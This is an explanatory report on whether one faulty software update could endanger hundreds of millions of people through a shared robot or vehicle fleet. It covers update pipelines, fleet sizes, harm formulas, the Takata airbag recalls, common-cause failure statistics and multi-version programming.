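# How much harm one faulty robot fleet could do, and whether a mistaken safety update could endanger hundreds of millions of people

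## Robot fleets, shared software and updates

A robot fleet is all the robots that run the same software or depend on the same remote service, whoever owns them. Businesses usually use the word for the machines one company owns, but the wider sense is more useful for studying faults because a software error is present in every copy of the software. If a hospital, a shop and a theme park buy the same model of robot, their robots belong to the same fleet. A company with eight kinds of robot, each running different software, has eight fleets, or one if a single server directs them all.

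A fleet-wide fault is an error present in every robot of a fleet because they all share the part that contains it. The fault may lie dormant for months, with no effect until something triggers it, such as a date, a place, an unusual camera image or a lost network connection. Makers often repair faults with over-the-air updates, which are new software sent to the robots by network, without a workshop visit. An update can also introduce a new fault to the whole fleet. This report therefore examines whether an update meant to make robots safer could, by mistake, endanger hundreds of millions of people. People count as endangered if they are within reach of a robot that has the fault, or depend on its work, whether or not they are injured.

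### What the robots of a fleet share

The learned model is the part of a robot's software that turns camera images into decisions. It is a neural network whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, learned from data rather than written by programmers. Every robot running a given version of the model has the same numbers. Many humanoid makers use a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and a worded instruction and produces movements. The market-research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) reports that Agibot, a Shanghai maker of humanoids, planned to launch its own general model, GO-3, in autumn 2026, and that its competitor Galbot has built such models for industrial work.

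Conventional control software, which programmers do write line by line, surrounds the model. It keeps the robot balanced, plans arm movements, limits the robot's speed and stops it when a person comes too close. The layer below is firmware, the small programs inside the chips that drive motors, read sensors and manage the battery. A parts supplier may sell the same chip and firmware to several robot makers, which makes robots of different brands part of one fleet at the firmware level.

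An error in map data can misdirect a robot as surely as an error in code. Tesla currently relies on Google for map data, according to Teslarati's *Tesla is building its own maps to fix Navigation issues* (2026). Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, told investors that the company is building its own maps, which will use information from all its cars. An error that some cars record could then reach the rest.

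Robots also rely on remote computers. Leju, another Chinese humanoid maker, supports its machines with cloud-based training and software upgrades that it developed with Huawei Cloud, Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports. Amazon goes further in its warehouses, where an AI model called DeepFleet coordinates the robots' movements. Robots with different bodies and on-board programs can therefore share one source of instructions, and an error in that source could affect them without being installed on any robot.

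The last layer that robots in a fleet share is their remote human helpers, who can watch through a robot's cameras and steer it or choose its next step. This is known as teleoperation. Most uses of humanoids are still specialised and often need it, according to *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. Helpers in one centre share their instructions, screens and network connection. They are also few, and a centre staffed for occasional requests would have a long queue if thousands of robots stopped in the same minute.

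An over-the-air update can normally replace the learned model, the control software and the maps. Whether it can replace firmware depends on the design, since some chips accept new programs through the robot's main computer and others need a technician with a cable. The operator changes remote servers directly and gives the helpers new instructions, although an update can change when a robot calls for help. No update can add a missing sensor. Many industrial robots have an emergency stop on a separate circuit that the main software does not control, so an error in that software leaves at least one way to stop the machine.

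### The path of an update

A safety update is an update meant to reduce danger, for instance through a new limit, stop rule or refusal. If a maker's humanoids have bumped into shoppers, a developer might raise the distance at which they halt from half a metre to one metre. The definition covers only the update's purpose, so tests have to establish whether it does reduce danger.

A colleague typically reviews the code, and a build system combines it with the rest of the robot's software into a numbered version. Testers run that version in simulation, then against recordings from real robots, then on a few machines in a laboratory or a closed site. They check that the robot halts at one metre, and they should also check what happens after it halts. A robot that detects a problem enters a safe state, which usually means it stops. Stopping is harmless for a slow cart in an empty aisle, but a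 two-legged humanoid that cuts power to its motors falls over, and a car that halts in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle. With the longer stopping distance in the example, a robot might remain standing in a narrow fire exit because somebody is always within a metre of it.

If the tests pass, the maker signs the version with a cryptographic key, which lets robots verify where it came from, and puts it on a download server. In a staged release, the maker first sends it to a small share of the fleet, perhaps one robot in a hundred, and sends it to the rest only if no problem appears. Detecting a fault this way depends on something triggering it in the first robots while somebody is watching.

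The robot downloads new software in the background. Many designs have two storage areas, so the robot can run the old version from one while it writes the new version to the other. It checks the update's signature, waits until it is idle or charging, restarts from the new copy and runs a self-test. If the test fails, it restarts from the old copy. The maker can also order a rollback, which returns the whole fleet to the previous version. A rollback works only on robots that can still start and connect, and some firmware blocks older versions so that an attacker cannot reinstall one with a known security hole. Containment time is the time from the first wrong behaviour until someone has stopped or repaired the faulty robots.

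Tesla has released software to a large fleet in stages. FSD v14 Lite is a reduced version of its driver-assistance software for older cars, which have a weaker computer. The company sent it to test groups in late June 2026 and to a wider set of owners some weeks later, according to the Israeli news site סרוגים's *לאחר העדכון החדש* (2026). FSD stands for Full Self-Driving, but a human driver must supervise it.

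The same cars have also had a safety update. FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla sent new and existing cars software meant to detect fog, glare or dust and warn the driver, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Tesla later updated that software again. In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), nevertheless opened an engineering analysis of the system's failure to detect poor visibility and warn appropriately (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). It had reports of nine incidents, one of them fatal, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA suspects that the protection works too poorly. Nothing in the case so far suggests that the update made the cars more dangerous than they were without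 it, as the claim about a mistaken safety update would require.

### How many robots there are

The figures for factory robots are fairly settled. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use in 2025 at 5 million, up 9% in a year, with more than 600,000 new ones installed. The Federation separately counts service robots, which do work outside manufacturing, such as moving goods or cleaning floors.

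Humanoids are harder to count. Besides the Federation and Counterpoint, Fortune (2026) reports a total from the research firm Omdia. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives a figure from Smart Analytics Global. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports the highest figure, from a Chinese industry body, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports Counterpoint's newest count, from December 2026.

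| Robots | Number | Period | Source |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Industrial robots in operation | 5 million | 2025 | International Federation of Robotics |
| Professional service robots sold | almost 250,000 | 2025 | International Federation of Robotics |
| Consumer service robots sold | almost 34.2 million | 2025 | International Federation of Robotics |
| Full-size humanoids sold for commercial and professional use | about 7,000 | 2025 | International Federation of Robotics |
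| Humanoids shipped | over 13,000 | 2025 | Omdia, in Fortune |
| Humanoids shipped | about 19,100 | January–June 2026 | Smart Analytics Global, in WAM |
| Humanoids shipped | over 22,000 | January–June 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| Humanoids shipped from China alone | over 40,000 | January–June 2026 | Committee of 100, in Tao and Zhang |
| Humanoids shipped | over 38,000 | January–September 2026 | Counterpoint, in IT之家 |

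Only the first row shows the number of machines in use. The other rows show sales or shipments, and the service-robot figures cover a sample of 238 suppliers. The Federation does not scale those figures up to the whole industry.

Much of the disagreement over humanoid sales figures comes from definitions. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) explains that the Federation's 7,000 covers machines above 140 cm, with or without legs, for commercial and professional uses other than research and entertainment. It excludes consumer and military robots. These limits leave out many machines. Counterpoint attributes more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 to entertainment, performance, research and data production, and notes strong demand there for small humanoids. It forecasts over 50,000 units for 2026, up 210%, which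 implies about 16,000 in 2025. Subtracting 60% leaves about 6,400, close to the Federation's number. The match is only suggestive, because the Federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said that research institutions and companies in need of training data also bought many of the 7,000.

Categories also vary between firms. Smart Analytics Global put industrial and commercial applications at more than 70% of shipments for the same six months. Perhaps it counts robots that a company rents out for shows as commercial, whereas Counterpoint counts them as entertainment. The Committee of 100's figure is the hardest to reconcile because its total for half a year of Chinese shipments exceeds Counterpoint's world total for nine months. Tao and Zhang do not define the figure, and it is best treated as an upper estimate.

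### The largest fleets today

Each of these totals includes robots from more than one fleet. The five million industrial robots came from many makers over many years and have different controllers and programs. China alone has more than 140 humanoid makers, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

Manufacturers' market shares give a better idea of fleet size. Counterpoint credits Agibot with about 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, over 43% of the market, and Unitree, of Hangzhou, with more than 7,000, or 31%. Smart Analytics Global has lower counts (8,400 and 5,900) but nearly identical shares. In the third quarter, Agibot's share fell to 28.8% and Unitree's to 26.1%, while UBTECH, which makes humanoids for car and electronics factories, rose to 19.8%. Agibot had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026. Its fleet can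 be no larger than that, since it sells three product lines and some early machines are probably out of use. Its largest reported group of robots working among the public is at the Chimelong theme parks, where about 1,000 should be in use by the end of the year.

Amazon's fleet is far larger. The company announced its millionth warehouse robot on 30 June 2025, across more than 300 sites, and IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) still put the number at over one million in October 2026. One site in Shreveport, Louisiana, uses eight robotic systems, all supported by Amazon's cloud servers. Because the robots are of several types with different on-board software, they make up several fleets, though DeepFleet and the cloud connect many of them. Many of the mobile robots work in restricted areas away from staff.

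Cars with driver assistance form the largest fleet that moves among the public under one maker's software. NHTSA estimated that 3,203,754 Teslas have Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. Tesla reported 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, and more than 10 million cars delivered in its history, according to Tesla Mag's *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct* (2026). Stumpf notes in *Tesla Now Has Nearly 1.5 Million FSD Subscribers* that Tesla counts outright purchases as subscriptions but excludes free trials. The difference between the NHTSA and subscription counts matters when estimating how many cars an FSD fault could affect, because a car can contain the software without its owner ever switching it on. Older and newer cars also run different versions. Tesla's robotaxis are a much smaller group, with 803 listed on the Texas register on 18 October 2026.

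### The fleet size the claim would need

"Hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million people. Dividing 200 million by the number of robots in a faulty fleet gives the number of people each robot would have to endanger whom no other robot endangers. That is 10,000 people for each of Agibot's 20,000 humanoids, 200 for each of Amazon's million robots, and about 62 for each of the 3.2 million Teslas.

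Amazon's warehouse robots could not endanger hundreds of millions of people through physical contact, because the company had only about 1.58 million employees worldwide at the end of 2025, including those who work outside warehouses. Amazon has far more customers, but a late parcel seldom endangers anyone. The cars come closer to endangering hundreds of millions, because a car in city traffic passes many more people in a day than it carries. However, cars in the same town pass many of the same people, and each car has a driver who can take over.

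If each household robot endangered a household of three, it would take about 67 million robots to endanger 200 million people. That is roughly two years of worldwide consumer robot sales at the 2025 rate, and all of the robots would have to run the same faulty software. They would also have to be able to cause serious injury, which small floor cleaners mostly are not.

The claim therefore requires a single fleet of tens of millions of strong robots among the public, a smaller fleet whose work keeps very many people alive, or a shared service or part that links robots from many makers. No humanoid maker is near the first condition, and IDC (2026), another market-research firm, expects annual humanoid shipments of only a little over 510,000 by 2030. The third condition is harder to rule out. A cloud service, a map supplier or a common motor chip could link robots from competing brands, and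 none of the counts above groups robots by the services or parts they share.

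## The difference between people endangered, people harmed and people killed

A faulty fleet can endanger 200 million people without injuring any of them. The claim about a mistaken safety update can therefore be read in three ways, which differ greatly in severity. The mildest reading is that the fault endangers hundreds of millions of people, a stronger one is that it harms (injures or kills) that many, and the strongest is that it kills that many.

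Estimating how many people a fault endangers requires only the number of robots and the number of people around each one. Estimating how many it harms also requires knowing how often the fault makes a robot injure somebody, and for how long this continues. Estimating how many it kills further requires knowing how many of those injuries are fatal. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly describes risks of every kind by their scope (the size of the group at risk), intensity (how badly each person would be affected) and probability.

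In November 2026, Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million vehicles because the air bags might burst and throw out metal, according to The Business Times' *Honda, Toyota recall 1.6 million vehicles over Takata airbag rupture risk*. The fault endangered well over a million people, but both companies said that no air bag had burst in those vehicles and that nobody had been hurt.

### Two ways to be endangered

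A faulty robot endangers people nearby because it may fall on them, strike them or drive into them. If it stops working, it can also endanger people who depend on it, even if they are far away, like a patient whose medicine a hospital robot should have brought from another building. A person counts as dependent only if losing the robot's work could injure them before someone replaces it.

The distinction matters most when a maker stops a fleet. Halting every robot usually protects the people nearby, but it endangers the people who depend on the machines. Anyone estimating the danger should therefore count the two groups separately before adding them.

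The formula for either group is:

*E = N × r − D*

Here *E* is the number of people endangered, *N* is the number of robots with the fault, and *r* is the number of people within reach of each robot, or dependent on it, before somebody contains the fault. *D* removes double counting. If three robots pass the same person, that person adds three to *N × r* but should add only one to *E*, so *D* includes the two extra counts.

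Double counting can make up most of the total. If 1,000 delivery robots each pass 500 people in a town of 100,000, *N × r* is 500,000, but at least 400,000 of those counts are repeats.

### From danger to injury

Some faults act once in each robot. An update might, for example, make every humanoid cut power to its legs the first time it restarts. The number of people harmed, *H*, is then:

*H = N × p × h*

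Other faults act at a steady rate for as long as the robots are working. A robot that sometimes fails to see a child might work normally for weeks between accidents. For these faults:

*H = N × t × λ × T × h*

The number of people killed, *K*, follows from either result:

*K = H × f*

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| *E*, *H*, *K* | People endangered, harmed, killed | people |
| *N* | Robots with the fault | robots |
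| *r* | People within reach of each robot, or dependent on its work | people per robot |
| *D* | Extra counts of the same people | people |
| *p* | Probability that the fault harms someone when it acts in one robot | none (0 to 1) |
| *h* | People harmed each time the fault does harm | people per harmful event |
| *t* | Time each robot is in use | hours per day |
| *λ* (lambda) | Rate of harmful events | events per robot-hour |
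| *T* | Containment time | days |
| *f* | Share of the people harmed who die | none (0 to 1) |

A robot-hour is one robot working for one hour, so *N × t × T* is the total work the faulty fleet does before containment.

In an invented fleet of 1,000 faulty shop robots, each robot comes within reach of 50 different people before the maker stops it, so the fault endangers 50,000 people. If the fault makes every robot fall once, and one fall in 200 injures one person, it harms five people. If the robots instead injure one person per 100,000 robot-hours, and work ten hours a day for five days, they complete 50,000 robot-hours. The expected number of injuries is then 0.5, so there is a fair chance that nobody is hurt. The fault endangers 50,000 people in both cases.

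Both formulas for harm give averages and rest on simplifying assumptions. The formula for a fault that acts once holds if the trigger reaches every robot. If the trigger is rain, for example, *N* should include only the robots that get wet. The steady-rate formula holds if the whole fleet keeps working until containment. If engineers repair the robots gradually, *N × T* should be replaced by the number of robots still faulty each day, added up over all the days. For people who depend on a robot, the days should be counted from when they can no longer cope without it, so a two-day stoppage does not harm someone with three days' supply of medicine.

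The values of *p* and *λ* are the hardest to estimate, because nobody has measured them for a fault that has not yet appeared. They also apply to the whole fleet, so if the true rate is ten times the estimate, ten times as many people will be harmed as estimated.

### One defect in 100 million vehicles

The Takata air bags are a good test of these distinctions. Takata, a Japanese supplier, sold this safety device with the same defect to most of the world's large car brands. Each bag has an inflator, a steel canister of propellant that burns within milliseconds of a crash and fills the bag with gas. Two French government inspectors, Auverlot and Ledenvic (2025), explain in *Mission relative aux véhicules équipés d'airbags de la marque Takata* how the inflators failed. Takata used ammonium nitrate as the propellant, in canisters that let in moisture. Over the years, moisture and daily temperature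 changes opened pores in the propellant. In a crash, hot gas entered the pores, and the propellant burned all at once instead of layer by layer. The pressure burst the canister and threw metal fragments, some as large as a coin, at the driver or passenger.

The fault lay dormant until a crash set off an inflator whose propellant had decayed far enough.

NHTSA puts the US recalls at about 67 million air bags. News articles, including one in The Business Times, often report this as 67 million vehicles, but many cars have two of the recalled inflators. At an earlier stage of the recalls, NHTSA counted 56 million inflators in 41.6 million vehicles, or 1.35 per vehicle. At that ratio, 67 million inflators would be in about 50 million vehicles. The usual worldwide figure, more than 100 million vehicles, may also mistake air bags for vehicles.

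The number of deaths is also uncertain. Auverlot and Ledenvic give 27 US deaths by May 2025, and The Business Times reports at least 28 by November 2026, with more than 400 injuries. For France, the BBC's *Deadly airbag fault sees 2.5m cars recalled in France* gives 18 deaths. The inspectors note that Honda has confirmed deaths in eight other countries, including Brazil, China and Malaysia. Counting just one death for each of those eight gives a world total of at least 54, well above the 38 that Automotive World's *Takata airbag debacle refuses to die* reported for mid-2023.

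| Place | Deaths | Recalled | Deaths per million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | at least 28 | 67 million air bags | 0.42 |
| France | 18 | 2.5 million cars | 7.2 |
| World | at least 54 | over 100 million vehicles | about 0.5 |

The French rate is about 17 times the American one. Part of the difference comes from the denominator. The 2.5 million cars were those under recall in mid-2025, which may leave out cars that garages had already repaired. Climate explains more of it. Sixteen of the 18 deaths were in France's overseas territories, where heat and humidity are high and, according to the inspectors, recalls reached far fewer owners. The risk in a few places can be much higher than the average for a whole fleet.

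Injury figures are even less reliable. In the United States, about 6.5% of the people reported harmed died. A French deputy's written question to the Assemblée nationale mentions 25 injured people alongside the 18 deaths, which would mean that 42% of those harmed died. Such a large difference probably means that many French injuries went unreported, so deaths are the safer basis for comparison.

With the US figures, the formula for a fault that acts once gives a *p × h* of about 0.0000064, or one person harmed for every 157,000 inflators. This average includes inflators that never went off because the car never crashed, and many that garages replaced before they decayed. By January 2021 carmakers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of the 67 million, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). An old inflator left in a car in a hot, damp place was much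 more dangerous than average.

If 100 million vehicles each had one regular driver and one regular front passenger, the defect endangered 200 million people. This rough estimate is too high if the 100 million includes inflators counted as vehicles, or if some vehicles had a defect on one side only. Even so, a single defect in a safety device may already have endangered hundreds of millions of people over some twenty years. At least 54 of them died, or about one in four million. On its mildest reading, then, the claim describes something that may have happened before, with far fewer deaths than a catastrophe would cause.

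The deaths also don't measure the air bags' net effect on safety. SlashGear's *One Of The Worst Automotive Recalls In History* reports NHTSA's estimate that air bags of all makes saved 50,457 lives in the United States between 1987 and 2017. The formulas above count only the harm a fault does, so judging whether a safety measure made people less safe overall also requires subtracting the harm it prevented.

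### Why robots could do better or worse than air bags

Fragments from a burst air bag inflator reach only the people inside the car. A robot moves around, so it can come within reach of new people every hour, including many who never chose to be near one, and it can hurt them without a crash happening first. A faulty robot can also injure several people one after another, whereas an inflator fires only once.

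The danger from the air bags grew slowly and at different speeds. Auverlot and Ledenvic cite modelling in which an unprotected driver's inflator in a small car stays safe for 10.3 years in Miami and 14.5 in Atlanta. NHTSA could therefore have the oldest and highest-risk air bags replaced first. A robot's behaviour, however, can change overnight. If a maker sends a faulty update to the whole fleet at once, no older group of robots fails early enough to serve as a warning.

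A software fault in a robot fleet would be easier to fix than a faulty Takata inflator. A rollback might remove the fault from most of a connected fleet within hours, while replacing an inflator requires a new part and an owner willing to visit a garage. Some French recalls had reached barely 40% of the cars. Takata also falsified test results for years, which delayed the recalls. The Takata death rate is no guide to what a robot fault would do, because some differences would make the robot fault deadlier and others would make it less deadly.

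### What counts as a catastrophe

Writers on catastrophic risk usually set their thresholds in deaths. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, would call an event with 10 million deaths, or $10 trillion of economic loss, a global catastrophe even if some region escaped it. An event with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage would not qualify. They deliberately leave the definition vague for events between those two levels.

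The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, gives a stricter definition in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016). ScienceAlert quotes it as covering events that would kill about a tenth of the world's population "or have a comparable impact". With just over 8 billion people alive, a tenth is more than 800 million. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed up to one person in twenty, according to HuffPost, so it falls short of this threshold, although Bostrom and Cirkovic include it in their list of past catastrophes. An existential risk is more severe still, because it threatens human extinction or permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future.

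If a robot fault killed 200 million people, the death toll would be twenty times the 10-million threshold, but only about a quarter of what would amount to a tenth of humanity.

If a faulty fleet harmed 200 million people but killed few, the deaths alone might not make it a catastrophe, but the cost could. The total would reach $10 trillion at an average of $50,000 per person. In a rich country, treatment and lost earnings for a broken hip or head injury could plausibly cost that much, though bruises would not.

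If the fault only endangered people, neither definition would apply until it harmed them. If it endangered 200 million people, it would have to kill one in twenty of them to cause 10 million deaths.

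## Why identical robots fail together

The formulas for harm give averages, but two fleets with the same average can have very different worst days. One might injure a few people every month, while the other injures nobody for decades and then thousands in an afternoon. The difference depends on whether the robots fail for separate reasons or for a shared one.

Each robot's joints wear at a different rate, depending on what it lifts and how far it walks. Engineers call the resulting failures independent, meaning that one robot's failure does not change the chance that another will fail. A wrong number in a learned model, however, affects every robot that uses the model. If a camera image makes one robot misjudge a distance, the same image will make the others misjudge it too. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several units fail because of one cause and not by coincidence.

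Robots that share a fault may fail at the same moment or at different times, depending on what triggers it. If the trigger is a rare sight, such as a child in an unusual costume, robots encounter it on different days in different towns. If it is a date, a lost server connection or the arrival of an update, they all encounter it at once. The Takata deaths were spread out because each airbag inflator was set off by a separate crash.

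### One failure a day, or a million at once

Suppose a fleet has a million robots, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day. On average, one robot fails per day.

If robots fail independently, the number of failures per day closely follows the Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare and unconnected events. About 37% of days have no failures, another 37% have one, 18% have two, and 8% have three or more. The chance of ten or more failures in a day is about one in nine million, or about once in 25,000 years, so a small repair team could look after the whole fleet.

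Now suppose that every failure comes from one shared cause, which has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring each day. Each robot is as reliable as before, and the average is still one failure a day. But now no robots fail on most days, and about once every 2,740 years, on average, all million fail on the same day.

After ten years, the fleet whose robots fail independently would have had about 3,650 failures, enough to measure the failure rate accurately. The fleet with the shared cause would have a 99.6% chance of having had no failures. A long run without accidents is therefore much weaker evidence of safety when the robots share their faults.

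### How little correlation it takes

Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians describe the position with the correlation between two robots' failures, *ρ* (rho), which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the two robots always fail together. The variance of the number of robots that fail in a day is:

*Variance = N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) ρ]*

*N* is again the number of robots, but *p* is now the chance that one robot fails on a given day. The formula adds two kinds of term. Each of the *N* robots contributes its own variance, *p*(1 − *p*), and each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of different robots contributes a covariance of *ρp*(1 − *p*). Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the fleet's size, even a small correlation matters a great deal in a large fleet.

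With a million robots, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, *Np*(1 − *p*) is almost exactly 1. If *ρ* is 0, the variance is 1 and so is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a day's count of failures differs from the average. If *ρ* is 0.01, the square bracket is about 10,001 and the standard deviation is about 100. If *ρ* is 1, the standard deviation is 1,000.

Even a correlation of 0.01 between robots' failures means that when one robot fails, any other particular robot has about a 1% chance of failing on the same day. In a fleet of a million, each failure therefore comes with about 10,000 more on average. The standard deviation of daily failures is about 100 times what it would be if the robots failed independently. In a trial with 1,000 robots, the same correlation would make it only about 3.3 times as large, so a maker could easily miss the correlation.

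The standard deviation does not determine how bad the worst day is. A correlation of 0.01 could mean that 10,000 robots fail together once every 27 years, or that 99% of failures are independent and the whole fleet fails once every 274,000 years. Telling these cases apart requires a model of how the failures group together.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest such model is the beta-factor model, which reliability engineers use for backup equipment. In this model, a fixed share of each unit's failures, *β* (beta), comes from causes that disable every unit at once, and the rest are independent.

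Suppose a plant has two identical pumps, and each fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million attempts. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a common cause that disables both (*β* = 0.1), that cause alone disables both pumps once in 10,000 attempts, which is 100 times as often. Adding a third identical pump would barely help, because the common cause would disable it too.

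In a fleet, each robot's chance of failure splits in the same way into *βp* and (1 − *β*)*p*. When failures are rare, *β* is almost equal to *ρ*. For the fleet of a million robots, it gives these results:

| Share of failures with a common cause (*β*) | Average failures per day | Standard deviation | Whole fleet fails together |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | practically never |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | once in 274,000 years |
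| 0.1 | 1 | 316 | once in 27,400 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | once in 2,740 years |

The assumption that a common cause disables every unit is often too strong. In *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026) model four self-driving designs and allow a common cause to disable only some of the subsystems. They split the failure rate of each complex subsystem into an independent part and a common-cause part. They assume that simple subsystems, which engineers can verify completely, fail only independently. In one design, three computers each work out how to drive and a voting unit follows the majority. If two computers fail and happen to produce the same unsafe command, the voting unit passes it on to the car.

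*β* is difficult to estimate for robots because learned models have no operating records comparable to the decades of records for pumps. The share also differs by type of failure. It should be close to 0 for worn joints and close to 1 for a software fault with a shared trigger, so a single value for the whole robot would mix very different risks.

### Safe for each person but not for society

Regulators of hazardous industries distinguish two kinds of risk. Individual risk is the chance per year that a particular person, usually someone heavily exposed, dies from the hazard. Societal risk is how often accidents of each size happen.

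Engineers show societal risk with a frequency-number curve, or F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows N, the number of deaths (not robots), and the vertical axis shows how many accidents per year kill at least that many people. The curve never rises from left to right, because any accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least ten. A regulator can draw a downward-sloping limit line on the same chart and require the whole curve to stay below it, so larger accidents must be rarer.

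A fleet can meet a limit on individual risk and still break one on societal risk. Take the same million robots, put each in the home of one person, and suppose that one failure in 500 kills that person. Each resident's risk of death is then about 0.73 in a million per year, whether the failures are independent or shared. If the regulator allows one in a million, both fleets pass. But a shared failure would kill about 2,000 people in one day. The limits on societal risk in this table are also invented:

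| Deaths in one accident | Limit | Independent failures | *β* = 0.01 | Fully shared failures |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| at least 10 | once in 1,000 years | practically never | once in 274,000 years | once in 2,740 years |
| at least 100 | once in 10,000 years | practically never | once in 274,000 years | once in 2,740 years |
| at least 1,000 | once in 100,000 years | practically never | once in 274,000 years | once in 2,740 years |

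The fully shared fleet meets the limit for ten deaths but exceeds the limit for 1,000 deaths by a factor of about 36. To meet all three limits, the maker would have to keep *β* below about 2.7%.

This calculation treats all the deaths from one fault as one accident. That is natural for a chemical plant or a dam, where an accident happens in one place. If the authorities recorded the robot deaths by address, they would count 2,000 accidents with one death each, and the curve would show no large accident.

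Some people would reject the second standard because both fleets kill 0.73 people a year on average, and if every death matters equally, it should not matter whether the deaths happen together. However, hospitals that can treat one casualty a day cannot treat thousands at once, so more of the injured would die. A town or country may also recover from scattered losses but not from the same losses in a single accident. These reasons justify some extra caution about large accidents, but they do not settle how much.

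### Why a larger fleet does not dilute a shared fault

Insurers can predict the average loss across a million houses as long as the fires are unconnected. For robots, dividing the variance formula by *N*² gives the variance of the average per robot, which approaches *ρp*(1 − *p*) as the fleet grows. This limit is zero only if the correlation *ρ* is zero, so any correlation leaves some uncertainty however many robots the maker adds.

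Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a similar result for the worst outcomes. They work at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and their subject is AI agents, programs that take actions such as making trades. Their definitions do not depend on finance, however, so the theorem also covers robots that satisfy its assumptions. They write the harm done by agent *k* as:

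*L*ₖ = *a*ₖ *M B* + *ξ*ₖ

*B* is 1 if a shared shock occurs and 0 if it does not. *M* is the size of the shock, *a*ₖ is how strongly it affects agent *k*, and *ξ*ₖ (xi) is the harm the agent does for reasons of its own. Nagaraj and Lee measure the worst outcomes by expected shortfall, the average over the worst share of cases, for instance the worst 1%. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent approaches:

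*M q / s + μ*

Here *q* is the probability of the shock, *s* is the share of worst cases counted, and *μ* (mu) is the average harm agents do for their own reasons. The number of agents does not appear in the formula. The average over all cases is only *Mq + μ*. If a shock does 1,000 units of harm per robot and has a one-in-1,000 chance each year, and other failures add an average of one unit per robot, the yearly average is 2 units per robot. The average over the worst 1% of years is 101 units. These figures are the same for any very large fleet, so the total damage grows in proportion to the number of robots.

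The proof assumes that the shock either happens at full size or not at all, and that it is no more common than the share of cases counted. It also assumes that the agents' own failures are independent of each other and of the shock, follow the same distribution and have a finite variance. The most important assumption is that the average of *a*ₖ approaches 1 as the fleet grows. If a maker gave half of its robots unrelated software that the shock could not affect, the shock term would halve.

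Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result follows the same logic as older models of bank lending, in which a recession makes many borrowers default together, however many loans the bank has made. They call their paper preliminary and its numbers illustrative. The theorem shows what follows if a shared shock exists, but estimating how likely or severe one is requires other evidence. For robots, severity would also depend on how long containment takes, whereas the theorem treats *M* as fixed.

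Their paper also considers agents that each run a different model but respond to one another, so that more harmful behaviour by some leads to more by the rest. If each agent passes on half of its peers' average behaviour, the fleet's average harm doubles. If they all pass on 20% in normal conditions but 80% under stress, the multiplier rises from 1.25 to 5 throughout the fleet at once, so the average stays unpredictable even in an enormous fleet with no common software. Delivery robots from rival makers might behave like this if they copied each other's detours during a flood. Separating the robots into groups that do not respond to one another would help, provided that the groups also face separate conditions.

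### Whether several suppliers restore independence

A buyer could try to reduce *ρ* by buying from several suppliers. Suppose four suppliers each provide a quarter of the million robots, and each supplier's robots always fail together. If the suppliers' faults were independent, a typical mass failure would stop 250,000 robots instead of a million, but mass failures would happen four times as often. The average would stay at one failure a day, and the standard deviation would fall from 1,000 to 500. This benefit depends on the suppliers' developers making different mistakes.

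In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether running several versions of a program and following the majority was as reliable as engineers assumed, and they reported the experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that examined radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

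Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. At these failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. For example, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student remembered the case where the angle between them is zero but forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same error. They did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment.

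The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Its results also showed some benefit from using different programs. In the published failure counts, about 80% of all failures occurred when only one program failed, although the least reliable program accounts for about half of the total. Some supporters of the voting method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, argued more generally in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish independence for software that must almost never fail.

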